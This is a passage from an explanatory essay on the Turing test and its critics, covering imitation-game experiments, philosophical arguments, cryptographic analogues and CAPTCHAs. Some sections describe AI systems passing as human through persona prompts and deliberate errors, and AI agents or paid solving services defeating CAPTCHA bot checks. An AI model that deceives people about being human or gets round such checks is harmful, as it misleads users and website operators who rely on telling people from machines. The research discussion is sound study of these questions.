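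At the end of 36 games, 17 interrogators were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were too unsure to count either way. Segersven and Henttonen had decided in advance that the machine would pass if the result did not differ significantly from chance, and it didn't. With so few games, though, the true accuracy of those who did decide could be as high as about 68%. A small experiment can show far more easily that a machine fails than that it passes. The New Zealand experiment was hardly larger, but its score of 36 out of 37 is convincing even with a small sample.

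The Finnish games took between 30 and 100 minutes, but interrogators asked only about five questions on average. Many relied most on language, often looking for colloquial Finnish, and those who judged this way were wrong more often than right. Interrogators who tested for the known limits and tendencies of language models did better.

### Voices, friends and an unsettled bet

Other tests in 2026 changed what the machine had to imitate. In the spoken conversations of *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges were right 73% of the time, so machines were still fairly easy to recognise by ear. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026), in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, went beyond conversation to tasks such as captioning pictures, associating words and estimating colours. They compared 37 AI systems with 636 people in 72,191 short tests. Judging by the title,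 people and machines have become harder to tell apart, though some difference remains.

In the Personal Imitation Game, which Wellyanto and colleagues introduced in 2026, a machine has to convince people that it is someone they know. They used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to build a system that imitated the paper's lead author. It could draw on 434,085 messages from ten years of his conversations, a personality test and a short autobiography. The interrogators were 20 of his friends and colleagues, and nobody told them beforehand that a machine would take part.

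When the system competed with a friend who was also imitating the man, interrogators chose the system in 7 of 10 rounds. When it competed with the man himself, they chose him in 13 of 20. Neither result differs significantly from chance, which in the second case would have required 15 correct answers out of 20. The friends' comments are more informative than the scores. The system had learnt the man's habits but overdid them, using too many emojis and repeating a favourite phrase at the wrong point in the conversation. One friend insulted it and became suspicious when it didn't push back. Only 6 of the 20 said afterwards that they had suspected an AI.

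People are not especially good at this game either. In an earlier round of the study, with groups of three friends and no machine, interrogators recognised the right friend in 17 of 30 games. The system's near-even scores are therefore a poor measure of how complete its imitation was.

None of these experiments settles the best-known bet on the Turing test. The inventor Ray Kurzweil bet that a computer will pass by 2029, and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet against it. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules, which leave the detailed procedure to a committee, and a published experiment can decide the bet only if it follows that procedure. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus have given an 85% chance that a machine will pass under the bet's rules before 2030, in answer to a question from Barnett (2020), *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing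 Test*.

### What a pass measures

GPT-4.5's win rate rose from 36% to 73% when its prompt gave it a character to play. The prompt changed how the model presented itself, without teaching it mathematics or improving its reasoning. Jones and Bergen reasonably argue that this doesn't disqualify the result, since every AI system needs some programming or instruction, and developers could in principle train a model to behave the same way without the prompt. But the model passed with the prompt's help, and the difference between the two scores can't come from a difference in the model's underlying abilities.

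ELIZA's score supports the same conclusion. It won about as often as GPT-4o with the basic prompt, though GPT-4o can do many things ELIZA can't. Some of the interrogators who chose ELIZA as the human said an AI wouldn't be so rude or sarcastic. They were comparing each player with their ideas of a person and a machine, and ELIZA didn't fit their idea of a machine. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness as interrogators conceive of it, and that intelligence is only part of that. Whether passing still shows intelligence is a separate question.

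Passing the test takes more than a set of tricks, however. A machine in the three-party game has to seem more human than a person answering the same interrogator and trying to win. Slang and typing errors may stop it from losing at once, but it still has to respond sensibly to whatever comes next. ELIZA can't keep that up, and its score fell further when the conversations grew longer. A high win rate is good evidence that a system can take a stranger's place in a short typed conversation without the other person noticing, which matters to anyone worried about fraud.

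The interrogators mostly asked about the other party's day, which limits what else the results can show. The results also depend on when the test was run. Interrogators who have learnt that language models can use slang and make spelling mistakes will stop treating these as signs of a person, so a model that passed in 2025 could fail with them even if it hadn't changed.

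## Whether the right behaviour is enough

If a machine passed the imitation game over thousands of rounds, with alert interrogators and no time limit, it would have shown that it can converse as a person does. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether it would have shown anything else.

The philosophers Ned Block and John Searle each imagined a system whose conversation is faultless, and argued that it doesn't think or understand. If they are right, we should describe such a system differently, but we have no reason to expect different answers from it. Robert French, Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford objected, more practically, that the imitation game is a poor way to find out what a machine can do. Someone who cares only about a machine's abilities still has to answer Hayes and Ford, even after accepting Searle's whole argument.

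### Block's table of conversations

People are easy to fool, and even those who know that a computer is writing to them may respond as if it had a mind. Weizenbaum's secretary, for example, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to ELIZA in private. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) calls this tendency "linguistic pareidolia", after the habit of seeing faces in clouds.

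In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) argued that a machine could have the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, including remarks that nobody will ever make, and still not be intelligent. The definition he was attacking counts any machine with this capacity as intelligent, which is a more demanding condition than any actual test. He left the interrogator out of the definition because he thought it silly to let intelligence depend on how gullible people are.

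His machine has a list of every conversation that people could type in an hour and in which one party always talks sense. Its programmers wrote the list in advance, perhaps by asking themselves what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second sentence. After the interrogator's next remark, it finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It does nothing else. The argument is then short:

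1. If intelligence is just the capacity for sensible conversation, anything with that capacity is intelligent.
2. The table machine has that capacity.
3. The table machine is not intelligent.
4. So intelligence is not just the capacity for sensible conversation. It also matters how a machine arrives at its replies.

Block wrote that his machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", and that any wit in its replies belongs to the programmers. He compared it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and uses each one's moves against the other. The man looks like a genius until someone notices the method. Block did not think this was true of every machine people design. If engineers built one that could learn and solve problems, he said, its intelligence would be its own, just as our intelligence is our own even if our parents worked hard to develop it.

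The obvious reply is that nobody could build the table. An alphabet of 26 letters and a space allows 27^300, or about 10^429, strings of 300 characters, which is about 60 words. The table could leave out nearly all of these strings because they are gibberish, but too many plausible texts would remain. On a cautious estimate, each further character carries about one bit of information and so doubles the number of plausible texts, which gives about 2^300, or 10^90.

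Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated the longest conversation such a table could cover if the whole universe were used to store it. He assumed that people talk at 200 words a minute and that each Planck volume, a space about 10^-35 metres across, could hold one bit, which he called a gross overestimate. Under these assumptions, the table could cover 37 seconds of conversation. Making the universe's radius ten times larger would add only about half a second, because each extra second of talk multiplies the size of the table by about 100,000.

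A table that size would also be useless, since a signal would take billions of years to carry a reply from the far end. When Shieber required the signal to arrive before the conversation ended, the limit fell to 27 seconds. Some work in physics suggests that the information a region can hold depends on its surface area rather than its volume, which lowers the limit to 18 seconds, or about 300 characters. With a more realistic storage density and a machine one mile in radius, the limit is less than 6 seconds.

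By the same sum, a language model with a trillion adjustable numbers, each stored in 16 bits, has room for a lookup table covering less than three seconds of talk. It therefore can't keep up a fifteen-minute conversation by looking up complete conversations, unless its interrogators stick to a very small stock of remarks. It may still recall particular replies from its training text, which matters more when it is asked to solve a published cipher.

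Block had anticipated the objection about size. He put the number of hour-long conversations at about 10^1500 and answered that his machine only has to be logically possible. He argued that a definition of intelligence that covers an imaginary toaster-like machine is bad in the same way as a definition of life that covers paper clips. The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2024) restated the argument in a blog post and conceded at once that "we obviously couldn't" build the machine.

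The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested to Block that the definition be amended to say that intelligence is the capacity for sensible conversation, so long as the machine avoids a search that grows exponentially. Block replied that this concedes his conclusion, because it sets a condition on what happens inside the machine. He seems right. "Intelligent" does not mean "converses well", and a discovery about how a machine works could in principle overturn a verdict based on its answers. But this conceptual point gives no reason to suspect that a lookup table produced any long conversation that has actually taken place, and on Copeland's reading Turing made no claim about machines too vast to build.

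### Levesque's two books for adding

Even if we know that a machine doesn't use a table, we still don't know what it does instead. The computer scientist Hector Levesque (2009), in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, approached this question through addition, a much simpler skill than conversation. He imagined a person who can't add sitting in a room, receiving lists of twenty ten-digit numbers and returning their sums by following a book.

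One possible book lists all the answers. It has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on through twenty levels. The person uses the first number to find the chapter, the second to find the section, and each later number to find the place in the next level, then copies out the sum printed there. The book needs 10^200 entries. Levesque put the number of atoms in the universe at about 10^100, so each atom would have to store 10^100 answers.

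The other book is a pamphlet containing a ten-by-ten table of the sums of single digits and instructions for using it to add one digit to a running total. The person adds all twenty digits in the right-hand column this way, writes down the last digit of the total, carries the rest to the next column and continues to the left. The pamphlet gives the same answer as the vast book for every list. Levesque argued that a person who memorised the pamphlet would have learnt to add, whereas one who memorised the vast book would only be looking up sums.

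For Levesque, the pamphlet and the vast book differ in whether the procedure extends to longer lists, not in the size of the table. The pamphlet needs perhaps one more page to handle lists of any length, but the vast book is useless for a list of twenty-one numbers. Levesque also considered a device that stores the sums of all pairs of ten-digit numbers, 10^20 entries in all, which was about the limit of what anyone could build in 2009. He said that a person who used it repeatedly to get through the list would still be adding, because the procedure is ordinary column addition with ten billion different "digits".

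This difference shows up in behaviour, because a tester who can't see which book the person is using can find out by adding one more number to the list. Levesque's example therefore supports the view that general ability can be judged from outside, provided the tester goes beyond what the builder prepared for.

The argument is harder to apply to conversation. Levesque pointed out that a smaller book with 10^20 of the 10^200 answers would be no help, because a list chosen at random would almost never be in it. But remarks in conversation are not random. Many strangers ask how your day was, for example, and a modest stock of replies can answer much of what they say. Block relied on this predictability too. He thought a limited table with some of ELIZA's tricks might do as well as most ordinary people, since they get bored, misread questions and ramble.

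### Searle's Chinese room

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) argued against what he called strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands. He had no objection to weak AI, which treats programs as simulations that help people study the mind (*Chinese Room Argument*, Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

Searle imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He knows no Chinese, so the characters are "meaningless squiggles" to him. The rules tell him which squiggles to hand out in response to the ones that come in. The people outside are asking questions in Chinese, and they can't tell his answers from a native speaker's.

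1. Searle does everything that a computer does when it runs the program.
2. He does not understand Chinese.
3. So running the program is not enough for understanding Chinese. Nothing depends on which program it was, so no program is enough.

The usual answer, known as the systems reply, is that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese, and Searle is only one part of it, much as a processor is one part of a computer. Searle answered that if he memorised the rules and threw the book away, he would be the whole system and still wouldn't understand Chinese.

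Levesque replied that this depends on the book. If Searle memorised a Chinese textbook written in English, he would learn Chinese. His argument needs a book that produces fluent Chinese without teaching any, and Levesque argued that no such book could exist, since there isn't even one that gives correct sums of twenty numbers without teaching addition. But he admitted that a person who memorised a pamphlet of rules for adding might never have heard of addition and might not know that the squiggles were numbers. Similarly, a person who memorised the Chinese rules might know how to give perfect answers about dogs without knowing that they were about dogs. Most people would agree that the first person can add, but whether the second understands Chinese is the point Searle disputed, so the comparison doesn't settle it.

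The systems reply attributes understanding to the whole system, so Searle doesn't refute it by showing that the man still understands no Chinese after memorising the book. The man carries out the rules in his head, but he can't tell by introspection whether carrying them out amounts to understanding. Block, who was also critical of the Turing test, didn't go as far as Searle. He thought that some symbol-manipulating systems are intelligent, depending on whether their internal states cause one another in the way ours do.

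Searle held that understanding comes from the causal powers of the brain, and that a machine would need equal powers to understand. He had already granted that the Chinese room gives perfect answers, so a contract it drafted in Chinese would be as good as a lawyer's. Because his claim is about understanding rather than ability, no test of ability could count for or against it, and his argument can't be used to predict what a machine will fail to do.

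### French's questions about Flugly

French (1990), a cognitive scientist, thought the test was too hard. *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* describes an island where seagulls are the only flying animals. Its philosophers can't agree on what flying is, so they decide to certify a machine as flying only if they can't tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. This seagull test rightly excludes bullets and soap bubbles, but it also excludes helicopters, jets and bats, which do fly.

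French agreed with Turing that a machine which passed the imitation game would be intelligent, but argued that almost no intelligent machine could pass it. People's answers to many questions depend on unconscious associations, which they build up over a lifetime in a human body. An interrogator can ask a sample of people such questions beforehand and then see which player's answers are closer to theirs. A machine that hasn't lived a human life will have different associations, and its answers will reveal this, so the test detects only human intelligence.

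French suggested asking players to rate, on a scale of 0 to 10, "Flugblogs" as the name of a breakfast cereal, or "Flugly" as the name of a child's teddy bear or a glamorous film star. Most people have an opinion, though they have never seen the words before. Banning invented words wouldn't solve the problem, because questions using ordinary words work too. French's examples included rating dry leaves as hiding places and purses as weapons. He added that even a being exactly like us except for having eyes on its knees would give itself away, because crowded hallways and long trousers would mean something different to it.

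Peter Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, replied with an experiment. He used a search engine that covered about 350 million web pages and counted how often words beginning with "Flu" appeared close to "actress", "accountant" and "bear", with a further word for context. The rates were 1 in 12,216 pages for the actress, 4 in 21,682 for the accountant and 421 in 508,833 for the bear. On a scale of 1 to 10 that made Flugly a 1 for an actress, a 2 for an accountant and a 10 for a teddy bear, the same order French had given. The program had no body and no childhood. (It presumably had a lot of teddy bears called Fluffy.)

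Turney had turned the questions into searches by hand. A rejoinder, *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*, reported that his method failed on other simple questions of the same kind because it ignores context and the relations between words. This criticism was probably fair to a program that counts neighbouring words, but it has much less force against language models, which learn from far more text and take account of context. Turney's larger point, that a machine can pick up people's associations from the traces they leave in their writing, looks stronger now than it did in 2001.

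GPT-4.5's wins don't refute French, though, because nobody asked it questions like his and compared its answers with a sample collected from people beforehand. Zhang and colleagues came closer to his method with word-association and colour tests, and found that people and machines still differed somewhat. If a careful interrogator did catch every current model this way, then by French's own reasoning the result would show that the models aren't people, which nobody doubted, but very little about what they can do.

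### Hayes and Ford on the artificial con artist

The AI researchers Hayes and Ford (1995), in *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, objected to the skills the game selects for. To win, a machine has to hide any ability that people lack and monitor the impression it makes. One Loebner Prize winner sometimes mistyped a word on purpose and corrected it at human typing speed. Hayes and Ford thought such tricks had nothing to do with intelligence, and concluded that researchers who aimed to pass the test would end up building "an artificial con artist".

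The standard for intelligent behaviour also changes. Hayes and Ford noted that mental arithmetic counted as a sign of intellectual talent until machines could do it. When ELIZA appeared, some people found its conversation quite human, but by the time of the Loebner contests, judges immediately recognised a program that resembled it even slightly. Some judges in the same contests took a woman for a machine because she wrote long, well-informed paragraphs.

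Defenders of the test can reply that passing it was meant to be sufficient for intelligence, not necessary. Deception also takes some ability, since a machine that gets a sum wrong on purpose has to pick the sort of mistake a person would make and carry on the rest of the conversation.

The reply answers the charge that passing is worthless, but the win rate is still a poor measure of ability, because it can fall when ability rises. In Jones and Bergen's experiments, interrogators sometimes recognised the human by a gap in knowledge, so a model can lose by knowing too much. Hayes and Ford compared the effort to disguise such talents to "gluing a beak and feathers onto an airplane". In their account, the early builders who copied birds made little progress, and flight advanced when engineers treated lift, power and control as separate problems. Of the objections to the test, theirs most weakens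 its use as evidence about what a machine can do.

### Dennett's quick probe

Dennett's *Can Machines Think?*, an essay of the mid-1980s, gives the best defence of the test as evidence of ability. A conversation with no forbidden topics can cover anything people can put into words, so nobody can prepare a machine for every turn it might take. A machine that copes with a few searching questions on unrelated subjects can therefore very probably cope with the countless others nobody had time to ask. Dennett treated the test as a quick probe of a huge range of abilities.

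Dennett illustrated this with a test for great cities. A city passes if, on a randomly chosen day, you can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional sports match, and eat quenelles de brochet for lunch. These things don't make a city great, but they are very unlikely to occur together in a place that lacks the other things great cities have. Dennett granted that a small town could cheat by hiring some musicians, athletes and a cook, and renting a cheap Rembrandt, but he didn't see why anyone would bother.

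Developers and experimenters do have reasons to make a program seem human, and a prompt that gives a model a personality takes little effort to write. The more serious difficulty is that a questioner has to probe a machine's abilities before inferring general ability from its answers. The interrogators who faced GPT-4.5 mostly made small talk, which gave them too little evidence for that inference. Jones and Bergen found that GPT-4.5 without its persona did not do significantly better than ELIZA with either group of interrogators. Questions that tested general ability would have separated the two programs within a couple of exchanges.

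These results don't refute Dennett's argument, because he claimed only that the unrestricted test is strong when the questioner is good. But they do mean that nobody can use his argument to treat GPT-4.5's 73% as evidence of wide ability. Shieber has used ideas from cryptography to work out what a good questioner could establish. Under Turing's rules, though, even a very good questioner has to look for whatever gives a machine away, and often that will be a quirk of style or unusually complete knowledge of a subject such as rivers. A questioner who wants to know what the machine can do would learn more by asking hard questions on many subjects and marking the answers without trying to guess who wrote them.

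## What questioning can reveal, according to cryptography

Turing's 1950 paper mentions a small program he had set up on the Manchester computer. It used 1,000 units of storage and replied to a sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. Turing wrote that he would "defy anyone" to learn enough from these replies to predict the reply to a number nobody had tried.

The program was part of Turing's answer to the argument that people can't be machines because no set of rules covers everything they do. A driver stops at a red light and goes at a green one, but may have no rule for a faulty signal that shows both. Turing agreed that nobody could write rules for every such case. But he distinguished these rules of conduct, which people know and act on, from laws of behaviour, which hold whether or not anyone knows them. His example of a law was that a man will squeak if you pinch him.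 A complete set of such laws may govern people's behaviour even if they have no complete set of rules.

Turing considered the objection that if there were such laws, we would have found them by now. He replied that on this reasoning, anyone who watched a computer for a reasonable time, "say a thousand years", ought to be able to predict it. At two seconds a reply, an observer could collect about 16 billion replies from the Manchester program in a thousand years, or one for every 630,000 possible numbers. Fixed rules produce every reply, but the observer may still be unable to predict the next one. The paper gives neither the program nor a proof that its replies were unpredictable, so readers had to take Turing's word for it.

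### Telling a program from pure chance

Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali (1986), in *How to Construct Random Functions*, turned Turing's challenge into a mathematical definition. They quoted the Manchester passage at the start of the paper and noted that their definition resembled the Turing test.

Their definition describes a game between a tester and a hidden source. The source takes any string of k bits and returns another string of k bits. It may be a random table, in which coin tosses have fixed a reply to every possible input. Or it may be a program that computes its replies from a secret key of k bits, by a method the tester knows. If k is 128, the table would fill about 2^135 bits, while the key fills only 128. The game has three steps:

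1. Chance decides whether the tester faces the table or the program, and picks the key.
2. The tester sends inputs of its choice and reads the replies. It can use earlier replies to decide what to try next.
3. The tester answers 1 for the table or 0 for the program.

Let p_F be the probability that the tester answers 1 when it faces the program, and p_H the probability that it answers 1 when it faces the table. The tester's distinguishing advantage is the gap between them:

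advantage = |p_F − p_H|

A tester that ignores the replies has an advantage of 0, and one that is always right has an advantage of 1. If both sources are equally likely, someone who knows how a tester with advantage a tends to answer can use its answers to identify the source correctly with probability ½ + a/2. Turing's forecast that interrogators would be right 70% of the time therefore corresponds to an advantage of 0.4.

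The vertical bars remove any minus sign, so a tester who is reliably wrong scores as well as one who is reliably right. The undergraduates in Jones and Bergen's experiment had an advantage of about 0.4 against GPT-4.5 and 0.1 against LLaMa, both with the persona prompt. By this measure, LLaMa was harder to tell from a person, even though GPT-4.5 was judged human more often.

Goldreich and colleagues call a family of such programs pseudorandom if every efficient tester has a negligible advantage. A tester is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of k, such as k^3, so it cannot try all 2^k keys for large k. An advantage is negligible if, as k grows, it eventually falls below 1/k^3, 1/k^10 and every other fraction of this form.

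They also showed how to build such a program from a generator, a procedure that stretches k random bits into 2k bits that no efficient tester can tell from random ones. The program stretches its key to twice the length, then keeps the left half if the first bit of the input is 0 and the right half if it is 1. It repeats this step on the half it kept, using the next input bit each time, until it has used all k bits. The remaining string is the reply. The possible inputs lead to 2^k different endpoints, but the program only computes the path it needs.

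To prove that this works, they imagined replacing the program with a random table in k small steps. If a tester could tell the two apart, at least one step would account for 1/k or more of its advantage. At that step, the tester would be distinguishing the generator's output from random bits, which by assumption no efficient tester can do. Such generators exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Cryptographers generally believe that there are, but nobody has proved it.

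Turing had challenged people to predict a reply, whereas Goldreich and colleagues gave their tester the easier task of recognising one. The tester asks the program questions, then names an input it hasn't tried. It sees the true reply and a random string, in random order, and must say which is which. They proved that if the program is pseudorandom, meaning that no efficient tester can tell it from a random table, then no efficient tester can do noticeably better than guessing at this task.

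They compared the tester to a physicist who knows that the laws of nature are simple and can run any experiment. Such a physicist might expect to work out the laws at least approximately. But if one-way functions exist, there are simple laws that no efficient method can work out even approximately, so Turing was right that a failed search doesn't show that there are no laws to find.

### How this compares with the imitation game

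In both games, someone questions a hidden player freely and reaches a verdict from the replies alone. The conditions for success are very different:

| | Imitation game | Pseudorandom function game |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden player | A machine or a person | A program with a secret key or a random table |
| Questioner | An average interrogator | Every efficient tester, including those nobody has invented |
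| Standard | Interrogators are wrong as often as with a man and a woman | The advantage stays below a stated bound |
| Evidence | The games people have played | A proof that depends on an unproved assumption |

An experiment with a few hundred interrogators can't rule out that a better interrogator would have caught the machine. A proof covering every efficient tester could rule that out, but nobody knows how to give one for the imitation game. It would need an exact mathematical description of what the machine is imitating, which exists for a random table but not for a person. A machine's win rate therefore always depends on which interrogators took part.

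Passing even the stricter test shows only that a pseudorandom program can do a random table's job, not that the two are alike inside. The program is a short, fixed procedure, while the table involves no procedure at all. Goldreich and colleagues recommend designing a cryptographic system with truly random functions, proving it correct, and then substituting pseudorandom ones. The system stays secure against any efficient attacker. By the same reasoning, a machine that no questioner could tell from a competent person would be as useful as that person for any work done entirely by typed conversation, whether or not Searle would say it understood anything.

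### Seeing that a machine succeeds without seeing how

Kearns and Valiant (1994) showed in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* that some very simple kinds of rule are impossible to work out from examples if standard cryptography is secure. A tester who knows that a machine follows simple rules may therefore still be unable to work them out that way.

They treat an eavesdropper as a learner. In public-key cryptography, Alice publishes a method for scrambling messages and keeps secret the information needed to unscramble them. A toy version of RSA, one of the best-known systems, uses the numbers 33 and 3. To send the message 4, Bob works out 4^3, which is 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. Alice raises 31 to the power of 7 and divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4. She could find the 7 because she knows that 33 is 3 × 11. In practice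 she uses enormous primes, and the system is secure only if nobody else can recover them.

Eve, an eavesdropper, can scramble any message she chooses by the published method, so she can make as many pairs of scrambled messages and their solutions as she likes. If she could learn the unscrambling rule from these pairs, she could read what Bob sends to Alice. So if RSA is secure, no efficient method can learn this rule from examples, even though Alice's computer applies it quickly.

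Kearns and Valiant then simplified the rule the learner has to find by including in each example the results of repeatedly squaring the scrambled number. Unscrambling then only involves multiplying some of these results together, which can be done by a reasonably small Boolean formula, one that combines bits using AND, OR and NOT. An efficient method for learning such formulae would therefore break RSA. So would one for learning finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of internal states, or threshold circuits with a fixed number of layers, which are a simplified kind of neural network. Any efficient method that reliably predicted slightly better than guessing would be enough, even if it didn't express the rule in Alice's form.

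Letting Eve choose the examples she asks about wouldn't help in general either. Under the same assumptions, Angluin and Kharitonov showed in *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* that such questions don't make Boolean formulae and several other kinds of rule learnable. So an interrogator who chooses questions skilfully may still not discover how a machine works.

These theorems rule out methods that would work for every rule of a given kind, whatever the source of the examples. They don't stop people or neural networks from learning many of the rules they actually meet. They also limit only what a tester can infer about the program. Checking whether the program succeeds can be much easier. Suppose someone gives Eve a sealed box and tells her that it unscrambles messages to Alice. Eve can scramble 100 random messages herself and see whether the box returns the originals. If it does, she has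 excellent evidence that the box works, but she may have learnt nothing about how it unscrambles them.

This is a problem for anyone who wants to use conversation to settle Block's question about how a machine produces its replies, but much less of one for someone who only wants to know what the machine can do.

### Shieber's proof by conversation

Eve's test of the box resembles an interactive proof, a method that Goldwasser, Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985. A prover tries to convince a verifier that a claim is true by answering questions, which the verifier chooses partly at random. The verifier accepts a small, known risk of being fooled.

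Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, explains the idea with two large networks of dots joined by lines. The prover claims the networks are different, meaning that no rearrangement of the dots would turn one into the other. The verifier can't check this herself because there are too many rearrangements to try. Instead, she secretly tosses a coin to choose a network, shuffles its dots, and asks the prover which network it was. If the networks are different, a prover with enough computing power can always tell. If they are the same, the shuffled copy could have come from either, so the prover can only guess. A prover making a false claim passes k rounds with probability 1 in 2^k, or about one in a million for 20 rounds.

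Shieber used interactive proofs as a model for the Turing test, though he did not claim that the test meets their strict mathematical definition. He wanted to answer Block, who had imagined a lookup-table machine that converses perfectly without being intelligent. Shieber accepted that such a machine is logically possible, but argued that conversation can rule it out in practice.

The first part of Shieber's argument is about sampling. If someone throws darts at random at a black and red board, and three-quarters of them land on red, then probably well over half of the board is red. Shieber replaced the board with the set of all possible conversations, and the red area with those in which the machine would reply sensibly. Suppose a judge samples k conversations at random. A machine that would reply sensibly in less than half of all possible conversations has a probability below e^(−k/16)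 of doing so in more than three-quarters of the sample. This bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and less than 1 in 10^27 for 1,000.

The second part is about storage. A machine needs little storage to hold its side of the conversations that actually take place, but the storage needed to hold replies for half of all possible conversations grows exponentially with their length. Shieber estimated, as he also did in 2014, that a table of replies filling the whole universe couldn't cover even a minute of talk. Even if the universe could hold 10^1200 bits instead of the 10^200 he assumed, a conversation of about 800 words, or four minutes, would be long enough to rule out a table.

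A series of one-minute conversations can therefore provide overwhelming evidence that a machine isn't using a lookup table, assuming only that the machine fits in the universe. Shieber claimed that Block's argument gives no practical reason to doubt that a machine which passes the test is intelligent. He allowed that some other argument might, and he did not claim to have shown that such a machine is intelligent.

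The calculation depends heavily on the judge sampling from all possible conversations, which real interrogators don't do. The people who questioned GPT-4.5 mostly made small talk, so their games are at best a sample of small talk, and a machine with no wider ability could do well in all of them. Shieber points out that judges can also do better than random sampling by using earlier answers to decide what to ask next.

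Interactive proofs also convince only the person asking the questions. Anyone could write out a record of the network game in which the prover is always right, since the verifier knows the answers in advance. Similarly, a transcript of a sensible conversation doesn't show whether the judge kept to subjects the program handled well. Shieber compares this to a rigged product demonstration, and says the only way to be sure a demonstration isn't rigged is to ask the questions yourself.

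A prover can also cheat by passing the questions to someone else. In the mafia fraud, an impostor poses as someone else by forwarding each challenge to the real person and sending back the reply. A program could pass the Turing test in the same way, with a hidden person writing its answers. Experimenters can prevent this by supervising the machine, but a website's operator can't see who or what is at the other end of the connection.

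### CAPTCHAs and what solving them shows

A CAPTCHA is a test, such as a distorted word to read, that a website uses to tell people from programs. The name stands for "completely automated public Turing test to tell computers and humans apart". Unlike in Turing's original test, the judge is a program. An online poll in November 1999 on the best graduate school for computer science showed why websites needed such tests. Students at Carnegie Mellon and MIT wrote programs to vote for their own universities. MIT won with 21,156 votes to Carnegie Mellon's 21,032, and every other school received fewer than 1,000.

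*CAPTCHA* (von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, 2003) defines a test that follows the pattern of a cryptographic proof. Most people must be able to pass, and any program that passes often enough must be convertible into a solution to a hard AI problem. The test's code is public and only its random choices are secret, so nobody can pass by finding a hidden list of answers. Von Ahn and colleagues called this a win-win situation because a website can keep out programs that fail, and a program that succeeds means someone has solved a useful problem.

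"Hard" here means that AI researchers agree a problem is hard and no existing program solves it. Cryptographers also rely on shared opinion when they assume that nobody can factor very large numbers, but if 1,024-bit numbers become unsafe, they can switch to 2,048 bits. Designers have no equivalent way to make a distorted word harder to read by program. A website can set several puzzles in a row instead. A program that solves 10% of puzzles would pass two in a row only 1% of the time, but the extra puzzles also annoy people and make some of them fail. CAPTCHAs have one advantage over ciphers, which is that they only have to work for the few minutes a visitor has to answer, whereas an encrypted message may have to stay secret for decades.

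An early success showed a gap in the argument. Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik wrote a program that passed Yahoo!'s distorted-word test about 80% of the time. They regarded it as significant progress in text recognition generally. But as von Ahn and colleagues acknowledged, nobody had proved that a program that passed Yahoo!'s test could read words distorted in other ways. Without such a proof, breaking a CAPTCHA doesn't establish a more general ability.

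In *Open CaptchaWorld* (May 2025), the best AI agents tested trailed people by 53.3 percentage points on a varied set of puzzles. A year later, Song, Su and colleagues tested eight models on ten kinds of puzzle in *HLL* (2026). Four models read every distorted word correctly. Average scores across all ten kinds ranged from 9.4% for Qwen-Max to 90.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. The two studies used different puzzles, so their scores aren't directly comparable, and developers have since released stronger models.

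The variation in scores between puzzles is more interesting than the averages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read all the distorted words but solved none of the puzzles that required restoring a picture from its tiles. Even Claude Opus 4.6 scored only 55.5% when it had to click icons in a given order. Scores also fell when Song and colleagues added clutter to the page or checked the steps a model took to reach its answer. A person who can read a distorted word can usually solve the other puzzles too, but these models' success at one kind of puzzle did not reliably predict their success at another.

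Practice can produce a high score as well. *CaptchaMind* (2026) provides 16,000 computer-generated puzzles in eight categories for training models to solve CAPTCHAs. A model trained this way may have learnt something general about images, or only how to solve puzzles in those eight categories. Testing it on a new kind of puzzle would help to show which.

Paying someone else to solve the puzzle avoids the AI problem. Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Gates*, tested seven commercial solving services and found that they largely defeated the puzzle-based checks, with a 100% success rate. Such services often combine human workers with software. The win-win argument doesn't allow for this case, in which the checks are defeated but the AI problem may be no closer to being solved.

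Many websites now use checks that set no puzzle. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 scores each visit between 0 and 1, based on the visitor's browser and behaviour. Ousat and colleagues found it on 67% of the sites where they detected one of four major systems. The solving services passed it only 23% of the time on average. But AI agents that it had rejected could later pass with the same underlying model, so the model's ability didn't explain the different results.

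## Other behavioural criteria proposed since Turing

Researchers since Turing have looked for other tasks that a machine could do only if it were intelligent, whereas the designers of CAPTCHAs only needed a task that programs of the day couldn't do. Like Turing, these researchers judge a machine by its behaviour, but most of them began with a particular complaint about the imitation game. Machines now do very well on several of the resulting tests, and people still disagree about what that proves.

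### A robot that can do everything people do

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad complained that typed conversation leaves out most of what people can do, such as recognising and handling objects. In *Other Bodies, Other Minds* (1991), he proposed the Total Turing Test, in which the candidate is a robot. It must do everything real people can do in the world, and people must be unable to tell its behaviour from a person's, though it doesn't have to look human.

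Harnad also wanted a test that would withstand Searle's Chinese room argument, in which a man carries out every step of a program without understanding Chinese. Harnad applied the argument to a robot that appears to see. If Searle works only with the symbols that come from the robot's cameras, he isn't doing everything the robot does, so his failure to see doesn't show that the robot can't see. If he also replaces the cameras by looking at the objects himself, he does see.

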